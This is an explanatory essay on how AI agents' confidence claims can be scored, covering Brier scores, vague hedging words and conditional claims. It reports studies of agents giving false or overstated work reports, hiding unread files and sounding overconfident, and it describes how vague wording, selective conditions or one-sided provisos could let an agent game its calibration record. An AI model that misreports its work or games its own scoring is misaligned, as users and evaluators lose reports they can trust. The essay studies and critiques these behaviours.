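# Which AI Agent Claims Can Be Scored, and How Vague Wording Escapes Scoring

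## What it takes to score a claim

AI agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or searching the web, and then write an account of the result. In these accounts, and in their answers and forecasts, agents often state how sure they are. Researchers test whether these statements are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. For example, about 80% of the claims an agent makes with 80% confidence should be true. To run the test, researchers need a probability for each claim and a judgment of whether it was true, but much of what agents write comes with neither.

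People act on agents' reports of their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, so its report often becomes the main record of what happened. They examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They define a claim as a checkable statement, so sentences too vague to check don't count toward that figure.

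Suppose an agent reports, "The data migration should be largely complete by Friday; I'm fairly confident." By Friday night, 190 of the 200 tables have moved, but the other ten hold half the data. Readers could mark the claim true by counting tables or false by counting rows. Even those who count tables may disagree about the deadline, because the last of the 190 arrived at 23:40 in California, when it was already Saturday morning in London. And even if all the readers agreed that the claim was true, they couldn't tell whether "fairly confident" was too much confidence or too little.

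Turning a sentence like this into a calibration figure takes four steps. First, the wording fixes what the agent is claiming. Second, a person, group or AI system, called the resolver, decides after the fact whether the claim was true or false. This decision is called resolution. Third, a formula turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Fourth, averaging the scores from many claims gives a calibration figure for the agent. If the wording doesn't fix what is being claimed, the claim never enters the average, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that it is missing.

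### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test a claim's wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every newspaper, instrument reading and log file, but has no judgment. The claim passes if the clairvoyant can answer yes or no without asking what it meant. The test goes back to Ronald Howard's 1988 article *Decision Analysis*. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team won a forecasting tournament run by US intelligence, says that a question that passes leaves little room for debate about who was on the right side of "maybe".

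The test depends mainly on the clairvoyant having no judgment. People with judgment can always decide whether a migration is "largely" complete, but two of them may decide differently. The clairvoyant knows the state of every table at every second of Friday, but still has to ask how "largely" is measured and which time zone "Friday" refers to.

A claim can be unclear about the event, the deadline or the probability, and it may be clear about some of these but not others. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection had rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a mock client, and reported that it "should start normally". The user tried it immediately, and it hung. The event and deadline were clear enough for anyone to mark the claim false, but the agent gave no probability. "Should" might mean 60% or 95%, and the failure counts far more heavily against the agent if it meant 95%.

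Present evidence suggests that a reader can hardly recover the missing number from the agent's tone. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared answers that models hedged without being prompted to (a hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment, such as "may" or "likely") with answers they did not hedge. The hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and the unhedged ones 40%, but three quarters of all wrong answers carried no hedge. As a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, the wording scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

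The migration report is easy to repair: "By 17:00 UTC on Friday 11 December, the comparison job will show identical row counts in the old and new databases for all 200 tables: 85%." The clairvoyant could score this version without asking for clarification. It includes its own resolution criteria, which are rules, set before the outcome is known, for what counts as true, by when and according to which source. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, likewise tells the agent to first identify the event, the measurement source and the resolution date. It also warns that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however sound the reasoning.

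A claim must pass the test, but human resolvers are not clairvoyant, so they also need evidence that exists and reaches them by a known date. Yang and colleagues started from 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. For 56 of them, the researchers could not establish what had been wrong because the records did not show the state of the work at the time. From here on, a resolvable claim is one that informed judges would mark the same way, using evidence they can obtain by a known date.

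Agents' forecasts about their own tasks meet this standard comparatively well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has agents state, at each step, the probability that the whole task will succeed, and scores each probability against the final result. Scoring the steps themselves would not work, since a long task has many valid routes and there is often no definite answer to whether a step was correct.

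Even a claim of "success" can be scored only against a specification. In a real database-migration case from Yang and colleagues, an agent announced "All tasks complete" after two tests had passed. The task required the same indexes on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables, but the agent's code skipped any table whose key already had a certain form. The researchers could mark the announcement as overstated because the user had written down what completion included.

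Precision involves what Tetlock calls a tradeoff between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve cleanly tend to be small, while the ones people care about, such as "Is the Eurozone stable?" or "Was the migration a success?", can't be resolved as worded. Tetlock suggests asking several small questions that each bear on the large one.

### The Brier score

Once a claim has a probability p and an outcome, 1 for true and 0 for false, the commonest score is the Brier score:

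(p − outcome)²

The Brier score measures loss, so lower is better. The repaired migration claim, at 85%, scores 0.02 if it comes true and 0.72 if it does not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the average score from 1, so that higher is better. *Scoring Rules* adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no claim.

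The score's main attraction is that shading the number does not pay. Suppose the probability is really p and the agent states q. Then

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give a reasonable-looking formula that lacks it, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who thinks an event 60% likely does best by stating 100%.

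A forecaster who knows the probability p exactly and reports it honestly still has an expected loss of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.19 at 75%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Some questions therefore lead to lower losses than others, whatever the forecaster's skill. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) contrasts forecasting whether a plane will crash, which almost anyone can do with a tiny loss, with forecasting whether it will arrive late. Two agents' average losses are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

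### Why one failure settles little

A prediction market put the chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the Obamacare law at 75%. When the court upheld it, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner objected in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015) that the market had also given the law a 25% chance of surviving, and that events with a 25% chance sometimes happen.

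The failure is still evidence, though weak. A failure is three times as likely when the true chance of striking down the law is 25% as when it is 75%, so it should move an observer somewhat toward the lower figure. A single failure refutes a forecast outright only if the forecast was 100%.

Judging a forecaster takes many claims. For this reason, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce and resolve questions by machine on a large scale. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent claims a 75% probability, about 75 should come true. Chance alone will often move the count up or down by four or five, but it would be hard to attribute a count of 50 to chance.

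*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. Agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and the same underlying model estimated the probability that each finished patch was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, the estimates averaged 77% and the success rate was 22%. An agent that said 77% every time on those tasks would average a Brier score of 0.47, while one that always said 22% would average 0.17.

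Saying 22% every time would also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which patches to accept. Tetlock gives the example of a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40%. Even if the events happen at exactly those rates, the forecaster has offered only "minor shades of 'maybe'". Such forecasts show little or no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The 60/40 forecaster averages 0.24, while one who gives the same events well-calibrated forecasts of 90% or 10% averages 0.09.

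### Five ways of being cautious

An agent that is unsure about the migration can express its doubt in several ways, and some are much easier to score than others.

| Form of caution | Example | What a scorer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability near 50% | "55% that all 200 tables match by 17:00 UTC on Friday" | Score it as it stands |
| Coarse claim | "90% that all 200 tables match by the end of December" | Score it as it stands |
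| Abstention | "I don't know whether it will finish by Friday" | Assign a value announced beforehand |
| Vague claim | "It should be largely complete by Friday" | Nothing, until someone supplies a meaning |
| Unfalsifiable claim | "It could still run into problems" | Nothing; no outcome counts against it |

A forecast near 50% receives a Brier penalty of about 0.25 whatever happens. An agent that has grounds for 90% but says 50% raises its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.25. The *Forecast-Dojo* prompt warns agents: "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you."

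A claim can be coarse and still be checkable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second answer is less specific, but it is still wrong if the date falls outside autumn.

Abstention, an explicit refusal to answer, has no truth value, but an evaluator can still score it. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a mistake, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the instructions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) for an error. If an agent's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3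 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). Models can learn to respond to such thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to answer or abstain according to a target that the user writes into the prompt.

Vague and unfalsifiable claims both escape scoring. Judges disagree about whether a vague claim came true. They may agree completely that an unfalsifiable claim did, because its meaning is plain and no outcome could count against it. For example, "the migration could run into problems" remains true even if the migration goes smoothly. Tetlock criticizes newspaper commentators for both habits in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, writing that their forecasts "can later be spun as correct no matter what happens". Proper scoring rules don't prevent either habit, because they reward honesty only in claims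 that receive a score.

### Strategic vagueness

Much vague wording is innocent. The agent may have no better information, or the user may not want details such as row counts. Strategic vagueness occurs when a speaker knows enough to make a more checkable claim but has chosen or learned not to, because being checked has bad consequences for it.

The gap is the easier part to observe in an agent, because the agent's log shows what information it had. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 68% of runs, they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. In each case, the agent had the information to write a sentence such as "I read 14 of the 20 files." The omission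 alone does not establish why the agent left this out. An experimenter could test the reason by varying the consequences of being checked and seeing whether the wording changes.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how humans and models express doubt, notes that people hedge partly to limit their accountability and protect their credibility if they turn out wrong. Training can make a model vaguer without any such motive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and those that score above average become more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for one common method, in which each batch increases a behaviour's weight in proportion to π·Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is how far above average those attempts score. Suppose one report in ten is vague, and graders mark vague reports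 slightly higher because they find fewer errors in them. The share of vague reports then grows, and at first it grows faster as they become more common.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "effective intent" to mean the outcomes that a system's behaviour in fact favours, whether or not the system has anything resembling a plan. The paper defines weasel words as ambiguous expressions that evade specificity and accountability, a category that describes the wording itself. Calling such wording strategic in a trained model means claiming that it became common because checkable alternatives earned less reward.

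## Vague words: unclear probabilities and unclear events

Anyone who wants to score a vague claim first has to find out which part is unclear. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) give two examples in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, both from the 2006 forecast for Iran by Stratfor, a company that sells intelligence analysis. Stratfor gave Ayatollah Mesbah Yazdi "a fair chance of making it into the Assembly of Experts" at the next elections. Anyone could check afterwards whether Yazdi had won a seat, but nobody could tell from the wording what probability Stratfor had given him. Stratfor also wrote that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". Replacing "likely" with 70% would not have helped much, because people could still disagree about whether Tehran had backed down.

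### Words for probabilities

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the questioner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

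No attack came in 1951. The warning's Brier score is 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%. The board had issued 29 such estimates by then, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

In 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs told him that a CIA plan to topple the Cuban government had a "fair chance" of success. The adviser who wrote the phrase reportedly said later that he had meant 25%. Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, asked participants in one of its workshops what probability they thought the phrase meant. The participants, who included financial advisers, political analysts and journalists, gave answers from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

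Some phrases are clearer than this. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met this threshold, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, because only 49% of analysts were that close to their most common answer, 60%. The coding agent's word in its report that the rebuilt plugin "should start normally" also fell short, with only 54% of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, 70%. Wark also found that policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities to these phrases than analysts did, so writers and readers can differ systematically even about a phrase that each group finds clear.

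Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They began by choosing 11 phrases and attaching odds to each, but soon decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started again from the numbers and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
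| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Writers could use synonyms, such as "highly likely" for "almost certain" or "we believe" for "probable". A forecast of 15% falls between two of the system's bands, and Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" but elsewhere explains it as about 25%.

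A shared table that assigns a probability to each word removes most of the error that vague words add to a score. Suppose a writer whose estimate is 63% writes "probable", and a scorer using the table enters 75%. The 12-point difference adds 0.12², or about 0.014, to the expected Brier score. Without a table, a scorer could read a word meant as 20% as 80%, which would add 0.36.

Kent left "possible" out of the bands. He wanted writers to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds they had no basis for estimating. Used this way, "possible" is close to an abstention, because it neither states nor implies a probability. He also wanted to ban modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct", which suggest odds without stating them. Kent persuaded some people but never got the agencies to adopt the table.

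### Words for events

Such a table would not settle whether Tehran backed down. Lehner and colleagues ask how to score the forecast if the crisis ended in a negotiated settlement. Iran might have backed down, the other side might have, or everyone might have been able to claim success. The word "eventually" also gives no date by which Stratfor's forecast had to come true.

Words for amounts are also vague. When Wark asked what range "considerable" covers, 47% of respondents answered that no range was suitable, and 40% said the same of "many". Those who gave a range for "many" most often chose 10 to 1,000. Respondents agreed far more about "next year or so", which two thirds took to mean one to two years and nearly all the others one to three. An agent's report that it has moved "a substantial portion" of the data is therefore vaguer than a promise to finish in the "next year or so".

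People who write imprecise forecasts defend them vigorously, as Lehner and colleagues found when they talked to some. One of their arguments is that numbers suggest more precision than the forecaster has. Kent's table largely answers this, because it shows that a forecaster can give a number with a margin.

Their other, stronger argument is that they can't say what they mean if every event has to be clear-cut. "Backing down" conveys that Iran will accept something worse than it has said it wants. A checkable substitute, such as "Iran will suspend uranium enrichment by December 31", loses this meaning, since Iran could suspend enrichment in return for everything it had asked for. Kent met similar resistance from colleagues he called "poets", who thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general idea. He conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a careful writer's exact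 meaning.

But the explanation of "backing down" also suggests how to keep most of the phrase's meaning. A forecaster could write down Iran's stated demands in advance and ask whether the settlement gives Iran less than it demanded. Judges would still have to compare the settlement with the demands, but they would all be judging the same thing. Forecasters who don't fix the meaning of their words in advance lose the chance to learn from their mistakes. For example, Lehner and colleagues expect a forecaster to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and as a high one if it did.

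### Scoring forecasts by inferred probabilities

Most published forecasts are imprecise, and their authors are unlikely to rewrite them. Lehner and colleagues therefore developed a way to score them as they stand:

1. Researchers list every event that a document forecasts without conditions, keeping the original wording, however vague.
2. Several readers write down the probability that the document conveys for each event, setting aside their own opinions. The researchers average these numbers.
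3. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the readers' numbers, separately investigate whether each event happened. They can answer true or false, lean one way, or say that they don't know.
4. The researchers score the averaged probabilities against these outcomes, just as if the author had stated the numbers.

One of their documents, a 2007 US intelligence report on Iraq, forecast that Syria would continue to shelter exiled members of Iraq's former ruling party. Three readers interpreted the forecast as a probability of 90%, 95% and 70%, an average of 85%. Both raters judged that this had happened, so the forecast was off by 0.15.

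The same report judged that Iraq's neighbors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability". The researchers split this into one forecast about violence and one about stability, and readers put the probability of each at 83% on average. For each forecast, one rater didn't know the outcome, so the other rater's answer decided it. That answer was "false" for violence, giving an error of 0.83, and "true" for stability, giving an error of 0.17. The researchers dropped a forecast about Turkey because one rater answered yes and the other no.

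The team applied the method to 237 forecast events in 14 documents: nine from Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's and two US intelligence reports. The readers agreed fairly well. Among the three who read everything, the correlation was 0.70, although one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. When two raters both committed to true or false, they agreed 79% of the time. Of the 237 events, 187 received an outcome and 50 did not.

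For those 187, the inferred probabilities were on average 11 points away from how often the events happened. That is good calibration for this subject, given that political experts in Tetlock's earlier studies were off by roughly 15 points when they gave numbers on clearly worded questions.

Other measures looked much worse. The average error was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for saying 50% every time, and even the events that didn't happen had an average inferred probability of 52%. Lehner and colleagues' explanation is that short reports for policymakers leave out easy forecasts and mostly describe what their authors expect to happen. As a result, 61% of the inferred probabilities lay between 70% and 90%, and forecasts in so narrow a range could hardly have done much to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't.

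Hindsight might also have influenced the readers, because they read 11 of the documents years after the events. To test this, the researchers had them read three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 early in that year. Those forecasts were off by 13 points on average, versus 15 for comparable older ones, so hindsight probably did not inflate the results.

A more basic limit is that the inferred numbers reflect how readers interpret a phrase, which may differ from what the writer meant. Kennedy's adviser reportedly meant 25% by "fair chance", but the workshop participants' median interpretation was 60%. The Cuban plan failed, so the method would give the phrase a Brier score of 0.36, whereas the adviser's 25% would score 0.06. The higher score correctly measures how badly the phrase misled people, but it would be an unfair measure of the adviser's judgment. Evaluators of AI agents must likewise choose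 whether to score what users took from a report or what the agent had grounds to believe.

Raters' judgments of whether events happened are less reliable than the probabilities they inferred. If two raters are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). Lehner and colleagues used this relationship to correct for raters' errors, and the results changed little. For example, among events with inferred probabilities near 90%, the share that came true rose from 80% to 84%.

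This correction assumes that every question has a right answer that a rater can miss. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether Syria sheltered the exiles. But two raters could know all the same facts and still disagree about whether Iraq's neighbors were a "major driver" of violence, because they understand "major" differently. The 79% figure combines disagreements caused by rater mistakes with disagreements about what words mean.

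### What hedges mean in language models

Researchers can now use language models instead of human readers to rate hedged wording. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), several models read a sentence and each returned a confidence from 0 to 100. They had human ratings of similar phrases as a guide and were told to judge only the wording, without using outside knowledge. This makes it easy to put a number on a hedge, but whether the number is informative depends on how the model that wrote the hedge uses such words.

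A model sometimes hedges when it has little reason to. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case where DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose the better way to bring on a sneeze. Across repeated trials, the model consistently chose the correct answer, looking toward sunlight. But it added phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident", which greatly lowered its inferred confidence.

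The opposite failure is more common in *Wrong with Confidence*, where 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The study measures how well wording separates right from wrong answers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which was 0.56. This means that if one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, there is a 56% chance that the wrong one sounds less sure, with a tie counting as half.

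The five models in the study hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a wrong answer is paired at random with a right one, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, only the right answer in about 8%, and both or neither in the remaining 70%. Counting those ties as half, hedging identifies the wrong answer with a probability of about 0.57. The study's figure is slightly lower because it also separated plain statements from emphatic ones such as "definitely".

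The 75.3% figure depends partly on what counts as a hedge. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements. They agreed only moderately at first, so they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The share of unhedged errors varied by model, from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. All five models were open-weight, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

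*Wrong with Confidence* also tested how models respond to unclear questions. It removed the name from questions such as one about Geronimo's tribe, leaving "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Of their 471 attempted answers, 52% were wrong, and the models mentioned the missing context or stated whom they had assumed the question was about in only 27. Someone who saw only the answer usually couldn't have told that the model had guessed the subject.

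A model could still be using hedges consistently in its own way. If a particular model always used "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a scorer could learn that and translate the word into a probability. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model to answer with at most one hedge per sentence, then sampled more answers to the same question. They measured the model's confidence in each original sentence as the share of these further answers that didn't contradict it. Each hedge's value was the average confidence across all the sentences that used it.

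Within one set of questions, these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. Different hedges also tended to have similar values, so swapping one for another conveyed little. A table like Kent's for a language model would therefore need new numbers for each kind of task. Even then, it would show the model's consistency rather than its accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

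Hedges become more informative when something outside the model chooses them. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, had models answer questions using supplied facts, some of which the researchers had removed or falsified. The models also listed relevant facts that they knew from training. A small, separately trained network estimated how reliable each of these was, and the system turned its output into a phrase: "I am confident" from 80% up, "I believe" from 50% to 80%, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below that. The models had instructions to match these phrases when they wrote what they knew in their answers. Pham Van and Tran then checked how often that part of the answer was right:

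| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
| No hedge word | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

For both models, stronger wording went with higher accuracy, but the phrases still overstated how accurate the answers were. Qwen's "I believe" answers were right 42% of the time, although the band for that phrase began at 50%. This may be partly because the system deliberately raises its confidence in facts that look useful, giving 67% to a useful fact that has a 50% chance of being true. Qwen also left out the hedge in two thirds of its answers. The results show that models can pass on a graded vocabulary when another system supplies it, but not how they hedge on their own.

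### When one agent rewrites another's claim

Agents often work in teams, in which one agent does a task and another summarizes the result for the user. Even a well-chosen hedge can be lost in the summary. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how expressed certainty changes when models rewrite text. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed. Qwen3 8B paraphrased this as a finding caused by the disease.

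Five models paraphrased scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, or rewrote them for newspaper readers and patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and judged whether one sounded more certain. People don't agree closely on such comparisons, but on a sample of 240 pairs, the model's judgments followed the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did.

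When the models paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they rewrote findings as news, the range was 44% to 75%. Published news versions of the same findings, written by people, differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases. Changes were less frequent in the medical texts, at 13% to 38%. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty of medical claims more often than it raised it. Larger models were not reliably better. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

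Repeated paraphrasing can make more sentences sound more certain than the originals. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive rounds, in which it paraphrased its own previous output. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

The test most similar to an agent's summary used 500 whole academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The method for judging these longer texts has been checked less against human opinion.

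Suppose a worker agent reports that all 200 tables "may" match, and its reports with that wording are right half the time. A coordinating agent then tells the user, "All 200 tables match." If the user takes this as 95%, the expected Brier score rises from 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, to about 0.45, even though the worker was perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who scores only the final report can see that the system is overconfident, but needs the worker's original claim to know which agent to correct.

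Telling the summarizer to be careful helps only partly. Belem and colleagues reduced the share of altered claims from 64% to 42% in news rewriting and from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing by adding instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average bias nearly disappeared, but many individual claims still changed. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that alter its certainty. In an agent team, this comparison would be easier if the worker passed on its probability as a separate number. Belem and colleagues did not test numerical probabilities or agents' work reports, so the rates for those could differ.

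### Where an inferred number is enough

The claim that the plugin "should start normally" was plainly false and lacks only a probability, so it can be scored using an inferred one. A scorer can ask several readers what probability "should" conveys. If they say 60%, the claim scores 0.36, and if they say 80%, it scores 0.64. This is a wide range for one claim, but the readers' random differences will tend to cancel out over many claims. If the readers all interpret "should" differently from the agent, that difference will remain, so the result is best taken as a measure of what the agent led people to expect.

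The same procedure fails for the claim that the migration "should be largely complete by Friday". Suppose every reader takes "should" to mean 70%, and by Friday 190 of the 200 tables have moved but only half the rows. The claim scores 0.09 if the resolver counts tables and 0.49 if the resolver counts rows. Adding more raters would show how most people use "largely", but not what the agent had claimed.

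The raters would have agreed if all 200 tables had moved, or only three small ones. A vague event can still be scored when the outcome is far from the disputed boundary, as it was with the exiles in Syria, but nobody can tell in advance whether that will happen for a particular claim.

When the outcome does fall near the boundary, the remaining option is to write a well-defined event and ask readers what probability the forecast implies for it. Lehner and colleagues suggest this method for comparing several documents. For the Stratfor forecast, the event might be that Iran suspends uranium enrichment by the end of 2006. Readers would then have to decide whether "backing down" would take that form and whether "eventually" meant within the year. One reader might say 60% and another 10%, and the score would depend more on the readers' views about Iran than on Stratfor's.

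## Conditional claims and conditions that never occur

A claim with a clear event, deadline and probability can still go unscored if it depends on a condition that never occurs. Suppose a coding agent tells a user, "If you apply this patch today, there is a 90% chance that the log will show no timeout errors next week." If the user applies the patch, anyone can score the claim from the log once that week is over. If the user doesn't, the log shows only how the unpatched system behaved, and the scorer has to decide how to treat the claim.

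### When nobody applies the patch

One option is to count the claim as true. Elementary logic treats "if A, then B" as a material conditional, which is false only when A happens and B does not. On this reading, the agent's claim becomes true as soon as the user declines the patch. The agent gets a Brier score of 0.01 even though nobody tried the patch, and it would have got a perfect 0 if it had said 100%.

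This reading also changes the probability an agent can truthfully report. Suppose the patch has a 50% chance of working and the user has a 10% chance of applying it. The claim is false only if the user applies the patch and it fails, which has a 5% chance of happening, so the agent could truthfully report 95% rather than 50%.

Another option is annulment, which means cancelling the claim without a score. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, annuls a conditional question if its condition doesn't occur. Honesty remains the best policy under this rule as long as the agent can't affect the condition. If the user applies the patch with probability r, the patch works with probability p, and the agent says q, then

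expected loss = r × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The expected loss is lowest at q = p for any r above zero, but when r is small, dishonesty adds little to it. Claiming a 90% chance of success for a patch with a 50% chance adds 0.16 to the expected loss if the user is certain to apply the patch, and only 0.016 if the user has a 10% chance of applying it.

The scorer can also ask what would have happened if the user had applied the patch. With software, a resolver can sometimes find out by restoring a saved copy of the system from that day, patching it and replaying the week's traffic, provided the copy behaves like the original. Most conditions outside software can't be rerun. Nobody can replay six months of a company's history under a different chief executive, so the resolver could only give another opinion on the question the forecast was meant to settle.

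### How annulment hides claims

If an agent makes ten claims, each with a condition that has a 10% chance of occurring, on average only one gets a score. If the conditions are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of the claims gets a score. A researcher who wants 100 scored claims from this agent needs about 1,000 claims.

How the researcher averages the scores also matters. An agent that assigns a 90% chance of success to patches with a 50% chance of working has an expected loss of 0.41 per scored claim. Counting every annulled claim as a zero would lower its average to 0.041, which would look excellent.

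Claims with rare conditions are often legitimate. "If the main server fails, the backup will take over within a minute" is useful to know, even if the server never fails and the claim is never scored. But an agent that can choose its conditions can distort its record by making confident forecasts about the results of steps that users rarely take, such as rewriting a module from scratch, and careful forecasts about the results of steps that they usually take. Almost all of its scored forecasts will then be careful ones.

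An agent may also influence whether a condition occurs. Suppose it offers 100 patches and says each has a 90% chance of working if applied, but only half would work. It then runs more tests and talks users out of applying 45 of the 50 bad patches. Users apply the other 55, and 50 of these work, or 91%, so the agent looks well calibrated. The extra tests helped the users, but if they had trusted the original claims and applied all the patches immediately, only half would have worked.

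Annulment also depends on the resolver noticing that it is needed. When Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve 1,499 forecasting questions, the agents annulled five. A person who checked 100 of the questions concluded that three should have been annulled, and the agents had annulled only one of those. These questions were not specifically conditional, but a resolver that tends to answer yes or no instead of annulling could easily score a conditional claim as right or wrong when its condition was never met.

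Asking for two forecasts, one if the condition occurs and one if it does not, partly solves this problem because one of them can always be scored. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the probability at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and at 44% if it did not. A coding agent could likewise say "90% if you apply the patch, 30% if you don't", which also shows the user how much difference the patch is likely to make. If users never apply the agent's patches, however, only the 30% forecasts will be scored.

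### Provisos that excuse failures

Some conditions are worded so loosely that people check them only after something has gone wrong, as in "Assuming the inputs are valid, the import will succeed: 90%." Metaculus annuls a question if events overturn one of its key assumptions. An assumption that the inputs are valid is easy to overturn, since most large files contain something odd.

Suppose the agent makes this claim about 100 imports, of which 70 succeed and 30 fail. Engineers investigate the failures and find an invalid input in 20 of them. Annulling those 20 claims leaves 70 successes in 80 claims, or 88%, close to the 90% the agent stated.

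But nobody checked the inputs of the successful imports. If two thirds of those files also contained something invalid, the same proviso would exclude about 47 successes, leaving 23 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 70%. In that case, the agent's good record would come entirely from applying the proviso only to failures.

The remedy is to check the condition in every claim, preferably before anyone knows the outcome. This is only possible if the claim specifies a check, as in "assuming the file passes the schema validator".

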